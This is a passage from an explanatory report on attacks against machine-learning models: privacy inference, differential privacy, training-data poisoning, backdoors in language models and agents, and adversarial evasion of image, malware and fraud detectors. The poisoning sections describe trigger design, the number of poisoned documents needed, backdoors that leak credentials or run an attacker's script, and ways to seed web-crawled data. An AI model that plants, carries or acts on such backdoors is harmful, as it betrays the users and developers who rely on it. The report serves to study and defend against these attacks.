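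Membership inference can also succeed on texts that are very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data, and even the easiest would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. A developer who tests only for extraction could therefore miss records whose presence an attacker can detect.

### Model inversion

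In model inversion, an attacker combines a model's output with some known facts about a person to infer an unknown fact. One study used this method to infer patients' genetic markers from a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker doesn't need to find a stored record, because the model may have learned a general relationship between the known facts and the unknown one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between memorisation and inference from context.

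Inference from the general patterns a model has learned can also expose people outside its training data. In the experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues, an attacker who knew a patient's name and a few medications did slightly better than guessing, and the advantage was almost the same whether or not the patient was in the training data. Leaving a patient's notes out would therefore have given that patient almost no protection from such an attacker.

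### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result of training. It is a property of the training procedure M, which must include some randomness. Take any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one person's record in D has been swapped for someone else's in D′. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

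Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, including one record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which on its own is a very weak guarantee. δ is a small extra allowance, which developers usually set well below one divided by the number of records.

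The definition puts a ceiling on every membership test, including those that nobody has invented yet:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

In the town of 100,000, the more dangerous test had a true-positive rate of 5 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no test with that false-positive rate could have a true-positive rate above 0.027 percent. An attacker who initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that someone was a patient could never raise that estimate above about 2.7 percent by studying the model.

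This guarantee limits only what a model reveals because of a person's own record. If a model learns from thousands of other patients that a certain drug usually indicates a certain disease, it can still reveal the disease of anyone known to take the drug. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had an average of 14 notes each. If a developer protects each note with ε = 1, the combined limit for a patient with 14 notes is ε = 14, a factor of about 1.2 million. To apply the ε = 1 limit to each patient, the developer has to treat all of a patient's notes as a single record.

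The procedure reduces accuracy because it has to add enough random noise to hide any one record. Suppose a lender wants to publish the average interest rate its borrowers pay, and every rate is between 0 and 20 percent. Swapping one of n records can move the average by at most 20/n percentage points, and a standard method adds noise with an average size of 20/(nε). With ε = 1 and three borrowers, the average size of the noise is 6.7 points, which makes the published figure useless. With 10,000 borrowers, it is 0.002 points, which hardly matters.

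To train a language model with differential privacy, the developer limits how far each example can move the parameters at each step and adds noise to the combined adjustment. Because the noise affects every parameter at every step, the loss of accuracy is harder to predict than when noise is added to a single average. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* applies differential privacy to a model that classifies radiology reports, because even reports without names can contain revealing details such as device identifiers. In a medical model, the loss of accuracy is likely to be worst for rare diseases, because a procedure that hides any single patient's influence cannot learn much from a disease that only one or two patients have.

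## How poisoned training data changes a model

The harm from a false training record depends on the training method as well as on the record. Suppose a delivery company predicts how long a trip will take by averaging its records of past trips. It has nine true records of 30 minutes each, and an attacker adds a false one of 130. The average rises from 30 minutes to 40, so the company now tells every customer to expect a 40-minute trip. If the company had used the median, which is the middle value of the sorted records, its prediction would have stayed at 30. The attacker would need nine false records, as many as the true ones, to move the median at all.

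### The attacker's problem

Jagielski and colleagues describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants to find

max over P of W(V, θ*), where θ* = arg min over θ of L(D ∪ P, θ)

- D is the true training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and D ∪ P is the two combined.
- θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the error that training tries to reduce.
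- θ* is the set of parameters that training on the combined data produces.
- V is a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the harm, and W is the amount of harm.

The developer solves the inner problem, the one with L, by training the model as usual. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P, and has to predict how each choice will affect training.

In the delivery example, θ is a single number b, the predicted time. If the false record is v minutes, training gives b = (270 + v)/10. The harm W is the squared error on a true 30-minute trip, ((v − 30)/10)². If the company accepts only records from 0 to 130 minutes, the attacker picks 130, which gives a harm of 100, compared with 9 for a record of 0.

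Larger models have no such formula. Jagielski and colleagues instead train a model on a rough set of poisoned examples, calculate which small change to each example would increase the harm, make those changes, and retrain. They repeat this until the harm stops growing. An attacker who cannot see the real training data can do the same with a surrogate model trained on similar data. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks on regression models multiplied the average squared error by as much as 156.

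Retraining a large language model after every small change to the poisoned data would cost too much, so researchers who attack these models usually write examples that pair an input with the output they want and rely on ordinary training to fit the model to them.

### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

In indiscriminate poisoning, W covers every kind of case. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows with the share of poison. They trained language models on data containing different shares ε of randomly corrupted text, and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They recorded the relative rise Δ in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text, and found that it roughly followed

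Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. In the delivery example, a is 2. If a share ε of the records falsely say 130 minutes, the average moves by 100ε minutes and the squared error on a true trip is 10,000ε². Cutting the share of poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth.

Halder and colleagues prove that this square law normally holds when the training loss changes smoothly with ε and the clean model is already at its best. Their language models did not follow it, as the fitted exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length. This may be because rare, extreme examples carry useful information, so a training method that limits their influence blocks some poison but also loses some of that information. In a simplified model that the team could solve exactly, this trade-off gives exponents below 2. Small amounts of poison then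 do more damage than the square law predicts, although the damage still shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison.

Targeted poisoning affects only chosen cases, such as one loan applicant or patients on one drug. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes 30 poisoned datasets of 10,000 examples, each meant to change language models' attitudes to one public figure (a scientist, athlete, activist or world leader). The attack shifted the models' responses for many of these figures, but by unpredictable amounts.

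*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) defines the poisoned examples in a backdoor attack as pairs (g(x, t), y*), where x is an ordinary input, t is the trigger, g adds the trigger to the input, and y* is the response the attacker wants. The model trains on these pairs together with clean ones. The trigger can be a word, a random string, a sentence structure, or a style such as imitation Shakespeare.

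A small change to the delivery model gives it a backdoor. Let the prediction be b + c·t, where t is 1 if the record has a certain rare depot code and 0 otherwise. The nine true records don't have the code, and the false record of 130 minutes does. The best fit is now b = 30 and c = 100, so ordinary customers get the correct 30 minutes and any trip with the code gets 130. Adding a million true records without the code would change neither number, because none of them contradicts what the model has learned about the code. A neural network learns in many small steps and needs more than one poisoned example, but the same reasoning helps explain why adding clean data does so little to weaken a backdoor.

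Ordinary testing can easily miss targeted poisoning and backdoors. If one question in 100,000 concerns the attacker's target, a test of 1,000 random questions has about a 1 percent chance of including one, and even then a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake. A tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger is even less likely to type it by chance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its largest backdoored models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 percent for a clean model.

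### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token dataset has to supply 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

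The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data for each set-up and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

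Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then a long run of random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, the team appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the output rose. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

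With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it failed, so the threshold is between the two. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that was at the standard amount.

| Parameters | Training tokens (approximate) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
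|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the poisoning was not clearly less effective on them.

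Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data, which varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the switch work more than 80 percent of the time.

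The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but it depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. In an experiment on GPT-3.5, the number fell from 90 to 20 when the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters, was raised by a factor of 16. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings therefore can't know exactly how many examples will be enough.

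The experiments also used behaviours that are easy to learn and measure. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes them as simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Making a model produce gibberish is much less useful to a criminal than making it leak passwords. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The most capable commercial models have far more, and nobody has published a test on models that large. Further training on clean data also weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

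### Replications and challenges in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in fine-tuning with a more harmful behaviour. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is more than ten times what GPT-3.5 needed to switch languages, although the two experiments differed in model, training method and behaviour.

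The one effect of clean data was to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2 percent of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

Adding clean data to poisoned data can even create a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the same model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German for 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the prompts that didn't.

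The delivery model suggests why. If every record carries the depot code, b and c appear only as the sum b + c, so the data can't separate the effect of the code from the length of an ordinary trip. Records without the code make it possible to separate them. Clarke and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A model trained only on the poisoned lists links German to the task of writing number lists, so it doesn't use German in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule out that link and leave the name as the explanation.

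The number lists rely on an unusual property of models trained on the output of copies of themselves, so the team checked other cases. They fine-tuned the model on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a kind of bird and got an obsolete American name. The model then answered 8.1 percent of Michael's general questions like someone from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names still in use raised the rate to 71.9 percent. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated data weakened the effect. Testing a dataset by training on it alone can therefore miss a backdoor that appears once a developer mixes it with other data.

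Hu and colleagues present the most serious challenge to the figure of 250. They tried to plant a more complex behaviour, in which an agent (a model that runs commands on a user's computer) downloads and runs an attacker's script when it meets a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through three further stages of clean training. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

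The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all training. A prompt counts as a success if the model produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Poisoned documents | Rare string | File path |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | no run reported | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.4% | no run reported |
| 50,000 | 0.8% | no run reported |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | 10.5% | 92.7% |

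The bottom row averages three runs and the others are single runs, which probably explains why 50,000 documents did worse than 2,500. Smaller models also showed no effect from 250 documents. The 92.7 percent figure falls to 50.9 percent with one attempt instead of 32, which is still high for an attack that hands over control of a computer.

These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. Length alone cannot explain the difference, because 2,500 of the short documents contained slightly more text than theirs and still had almost no effect. The behaviour may be harder to learn, or the later training may have erased most of it. Hu and colleagues couldn't easily separate these explanations, because the model could not act as an agent until the later training taught it to.

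Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a software manual might, achieved the 92.7 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for documents that showed conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. The prose documents are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

### Whether later training removes the effect

Developers put a pretrained model through several more stages before release, and a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives them. Evidence on whether backdoors survive is mixed. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, and for the open model, similar training cut it almost to zero. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker poisoned 2 percent of the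 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then produced harmful answers more than 90 percent of the time, but later clean preference training, which rewards the responses people prefer, disabled the backdoor.

Other backdoors survived further training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data for four different purposes. The attacks meant to produce gibberish, instil false beliefs and steal hidden instructions all measurably survived the later training. The backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests survived less well. The file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues hardly changed, going from 92.0 percent after the first stage of further training to 92.7 percent after the last.

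One explanation for most of these results is that later training removes the behaviours it directly corrects. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that answers them, but it contains little about file paths. This explanation is incomplete, though. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples with no obvious connection to either company. Even so, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept only about 40 percent of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent.

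That result also conflicts with Hu and colleagues' finding on the effect of model size. The success rate for their file-path trigger rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Both findings may be right, because Graf and colleagues planted a general preference without a trigger, and most of their models were smaller. Neither finding reliably predicts the effect on a model a hundred times larger.

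### How an outsider's text reaches a training set

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that outsiders could cheaply tamper with the data used to train large models. They exploited datasets that are only lists of web addresses. When the owner of a web domain lets its registration lapse, anyone can buy the name and change what users of the list download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost at about $60 for 0.01 percent, or about 40,000 images, of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images. The team also showed that an attacker could poison datasets copied from Wikipedia by making false edits. Volunteers may soon reverse an edit, but a dataset copied before then will keep it.

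At the time, 0.01 percent looked like a small share of the training data. Souly and colleagues' results make it look larger, because their 250 poisoned documents made up a far smaller share. Later work has also extended the threat beyond a few well-known sources. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. Most of the rest come from ordinary websites, many of which let strangers post comments.

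Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a finished dataset. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages and replaced existing comments with their own. Of these, 71.9 percent survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Filters for length, language and quality, which judge the whole page, then let through 5.5 percent of the rest:

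0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

This is nearly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The figure somewhat overstates what an attacker could do, because moderators and login rules would stop some of the posts. The same method showed that attackers could not use online ads, because the text of the ads is not in the part of the page that crawlers save.

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try to poison about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But comparing this attack with Souly and colleagues' experiment overstates its strength, because the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. In total, 250 of them would contain some 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment. Gibberish may also be removed before training, because some developers now have a language model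 rewrite scraped text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose.

Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. A dishonest contractor, or an outsider who gets hired as one, could submit poisoned examples. A company might also fine-tune on a public dataset without checking who wrote it. Hu and colleagues point out that developers usually keep fine-tuning data private and select it carefully, which makes it harder to reach than the open web. But an attacker who gains access may need very few examples. One contractor could plausibly write the 90 examples that were enough to change GPT-3.5's language. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical it is to poison fine-tuning data than on how practical it is to poison the web.

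### Campaigns to poison AI models

Some people are openly trying to poison AI models as a protest. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project launched in January 2026 whose members say they want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The project supplies links for website owners to hide in their pages. These links lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs.

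The project is mainly indiscriminate poisoning, which clean data dilutes. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the data for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens would take 11 billion tokens, about 26,000 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The project can generate unlimited text, but it also needs many websites to carry the links and developers who fail to filter out the text. Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part and how easily AI companies could remove the data. If the project succeeded, much of the harm would fall on people who use the models to write software and on the customers of that software.

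TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a wider movement with similar aims. The best-known apparent success comes from Reddit. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a group there, which it calls both r/poison and r/poisonai, had gained 46,000 followers since January. Members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For some time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated this claim to people who asked whether the president was dead. The summary appears to have been corrected since. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

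The incident is weak evidence of training-data poisoning. An AI search tool typically fetches current web pages and has a model summarize them, so a false page can change the summary without changing the model's parameters. The falsehood can disappear once the search engine stops fetching that page, whereas an error in the parameters would remain until someone retrained or edited the model.

Neither Landymore nor AdNews reports any effect of these campaigns on a trained model. Researchers could test for an effect by turning off a model's web access, asking it about a false claim that only the campaign had spread, and comparing its answer with that of a version trained before the campaign began. This test would suit the rabies story better than Poison Fountain's faulty code, because buggy code was common on the web long before the project started.

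## Evasion: altered inputs to a trained model

An evasion attacker alters only the input to a trained model, such as a scan, a payment or a computer file, and leaves the training data and parameters unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that it worked on spam filters. Interest grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues fooled image classifiers with changes that people could hardly see (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013).

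### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues treat the attack as a search. Let x be an image, written as a list of m pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the class that the model assigns to it. The attacker wants the model to choose a wrong class l, and looks for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. The last condition ensures that the result is still a valid image. For a payment or a computer file, the attacker would replace this condition with a list of the changes possible in practice. Many attacks instead fix a limit ε on the change to each feature and look for the most damaging change within that limit.

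The second version is easy to solve for a linear model. Suppose a bank's fraud detector adds up 100 features of a payment, each with a weight of 0.1, and blocks the payment if the score is too high. Lowering every feature by 0.1 lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, so a payment that scored 0.8 above the limit now gets through. If some weights were negative, the attacker would raise those features instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the score can shift by εmn, where ε is the size of the change to each feature, m is now the average size of the weights and n is the number of features. An image may have hundreds of thousands of features, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score.

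Random changes are much less effective because they mostly cancel out. If each of the 100 features moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the score would typically shift by only about 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar contrast with handwritten digits. Their model still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. It classified none correctly when the changes were about a sixteenth as large but chosen to cause errors.

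A neural network does not simply add up weighted features, but for small changes its output often behaves roughly as if it did. The gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would raise the model's error, takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method sets

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the error, θ the parameters and y the correct answer. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the error. With ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of altered digits that people could still read, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

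The method works, but researchers disagree about why. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Ilyas and others argue that models are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but are easily disrupted by small changes. If so, the weakness comes partly from the dataset, and models trained on similar data should share it.

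### Surrogate models and the value of training data

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient. An attacker who lacks them can train a surrogate model, prepare the altered input on that, and then submit it to the target. Attacks often transfer this way, even between models trained on separate data. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) find that success depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity, for poisoning as well as evasion.

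Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how much the surrogate's training data affects an attack's success. Their target model detected diabetic eye disease and was trained on about 39,000 images. They trained surrogates on the same images, on an equal number of other images from the same collection, or on half as many. They then changed each pixel of the input images by at most 1 percent of the brightness range. The table gives the target's AUC, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

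| Surrogate's training images | Same network design as target | Different design |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The target's own images | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| As many other images | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Half as many other images | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A thief who copied the original images could therefore attack more effectively than someone with similar ones, but similar images were enough to do serious damage. For chest X-rays, the advantage almost disappeared when the surrogate had a different design: the AUC was 0.64 with the original images and 0.65 with others.

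Starting from the same pretrained network can make a target model and an attacker's surrogate more alike in their weaknesses than training on the same data does. Many developers of medical models fine-tune a public network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. When Bortsova and colleagues did this for both a target and a surrogate of the same design, using the same eye images, the attack reduced the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, so it ranked nearly every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one. In another test, the target used only about 3,900 private images and the surrogate used none of them, but the AUC still fell from 0.88 to 0.13. A hospital that keeps its scans secret may therefore still be vulnerable to this attack if it builds on a well-known public model.

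Attackers may not need any medical images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used everyday photographs to calculate a single faint pattern that they could add to any scan. It changed about 80 percent of a model's predictions for skin images and 50 percent for chest X-rays. The 50 percent figure understates the effect because half of the X-rays were already normal. The pattern made the model call most X-rays normal, so it missed most of the pneumonia. However, the researchers had the target model's parameters, which an outsider might not have.

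An attacker who has neither the training data nor the parameters of a target model can still learn from its answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which Papernot and others trained a surrogate model using only the labels that the target returned. They then used the surrogate to prepare altered inputs, and more than 84 percent of these misled the target.

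### Do laboratory attacks assume too much access?

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, object that many experiments give the attacker the same dataset, network design and balance between classes as the target, which real attackers rarely have. They collected separate image sets from Google and Bing, trained 72 models and ran nearly 13,000 tests. Mismatches of all three kinds weakened the attacks, and many attacks almost failed when the network designs differed. Crude changes, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square, beat the mathematical methods in 261 of 1,008 comparisons.

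Attackers also can't be sure that an attack will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights and found noticeable differences in how well their attacks worked. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) adds that attackers usually have much less data than the commercial services they target.

The objection is strongest when an attacker gets only one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. A website that accepts unlimited uploads allows that many attempts, but a bank that freezes an account after a few suspicious payments does not. Some attackers also have good access because they work inside the organisation or the target is an open model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason for testing with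 full access is to measure the worst case, so those results should not be read as a typical criminal's success rate.

### Medical images

As early as 2019, Finlayson and others warned that evasion could threaten medical AI. Drawing on that work, Bortsova and colleagues explain that a clinic or insurer could alter an image to influence a payment, and a company could alter trial images to make its drug look effective. These attackers may already have legitimate access to the files, so they would not need to break in.

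Bortsova and colleagues found that Finlayson's experiments and the other medical studies of transferred attacks had all trained the surrogate model on the target's own data. Those studies therefore probably overstate the danger that outsiders pose to a hospital with private data, though less so for insiders. When Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixel changes within each eye image, the AUC stayed at 0.85, so the attack's damage came from the arrangement of the changes, not from a general loss of image quality.

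The researchers checked by eye and with a standard similarity measure whether the changes were subtle enough, but they did not test whether doctors would notice them. The changes were almost invisible in eye images but slightly visible in X-rays. A doctor who also reads the scan may catch the model's error, because evasion leaves the signs of disease in the picture.

Evasion attacks no longer require much technical skill. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests, including the fast gradient sign method. The agents had to write all the code themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 of their runs, at an average cost of less than a dollar. Hospitals could use such agents to check their own models, but an attacker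 with the same access to a model and its data could use them too.

### Malware and fraud

Altered malware (harmful software) has to keep working, whereas an altered image only has to look right. This limits the changes an attacker can make but doesn't necessarily prevent the attack. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) showed that attackers could easily evade systems that detect malware in PDF files. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which a program repeatedly altered 500 malicious PDFs, using the detectors' scores to choose the most promising versions. It produced nearly 17,000 variants and evaded both detectors it was tested on every time. Attacks on PDF detectors are weaker when the attacker has to rely on substitute data, but *Towards Adversarial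 Malware Detection* (2018) concludes that they can still be very effective.

In payment fraud, a thief can choose the time and amount of a payment but can't rewrite the account's history. If the thief controls only 10 of the 100 features in the bank example, changing each by 0.1 shifts the score by 0.1, instead of the 1.0 possible with all 100. To get the full shift, the thief would have to change each of the ten by 1.0, perhaps by splitting one large theft into many small ones, which takes longer and may earn less. Vassilev and colleagues note a related problem in network security, where methods designed for images often produce inputs that could not exist in practice.

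Some real fraud cases have used simple methods to evade identity checks and phishing detectors. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by users seeking unemployment benefits. Many used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating gradients. Neither the ID.me figure nor the phishing sample shows how often evasion succeeds, because the first counts only attempts and the second leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely.

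### Adversarial training and its cost

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training examples as an attacker would, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the error on original and altered examples:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + r, y)

The developer recalculates the alteration r throughout training so that the altered examples keep exploiting the model's current weaknesses. This reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly, but on harder tasks the method has clearly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

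*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, there was a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. These 90 were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks on unaltered images, depending on the test, though other differences in training may explain part of the gap. On ImageNet, their accuracy on unaltered images averaged 73.1 percent, 8.5 points below the ordinary networks, and their accuracy under attack was only 46.7 percent.

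Based on these averages, if an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than roughly 15 percent of images are attacked. A hospital that expects very few attacks could therefore harm more patients with the defence than without it. A fraud detector may be a better candidate, because criminals choose the payments worth most to them and each missed attack can be expensive.

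Adversarial training can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than ordinary ones, so a developer who publishes a well-defended model may help others attack different systems. Other defences can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but they reduce accuracy or require a lot of computing power. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider even small, limited changes a largely unsolved problem. They argue that language models are harder still to defend, because an attacker can submit any text and no simple formula defines a harmful answer.

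### How evasion differs from poisoning

Evasion usually harms fewer people at a time than poisoning, but its underlying cause is harder to remove.

| | Evasion | Poisoning without a trigger | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The input; knowledge of the model or data helps | The training data | The training data, then the input |
| Persistence | One decision, unless the attacker repeats it | Until the developer repairs or replaces the model | Hidden in the model until someone presents the trigger |
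| People affected | Usually those whose inputs the attacker alters | From one person to everyone the model is used on | Those whose inputs contain the trigger |
| Repair | Correct the decision; reducing the weakness means retraining, often with lower accuracy | Find the poisoned data and retrain without it | The same, once someone has discovered the backdoor |

Evasion can affect more people if one change works on many inputs. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, found single patterns that could fool models that detect skin cancer, eye disease and pneumonia. An intruder who made a hospital's imaging software add such a pattern to every scan could affect as many patients as a poisoned model would, but removing the intruder's code would end the attack without retraining the model.

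*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) explains that researchers had focused less on poisoning than on evasion because they thought attackers were unlikely to reach the training data. That assumption is reasonable for a model trained on a private archive of scans, but not for one trained on web pages that strangers can edit.

A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker poisons the training data to create a weakness and, if the poisoning works, already knows which change to the input will exploit it. An attacker who uses evasion alone has to search for a weakness that ordinary training left by accident.

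## How one kind of loss leads to the other

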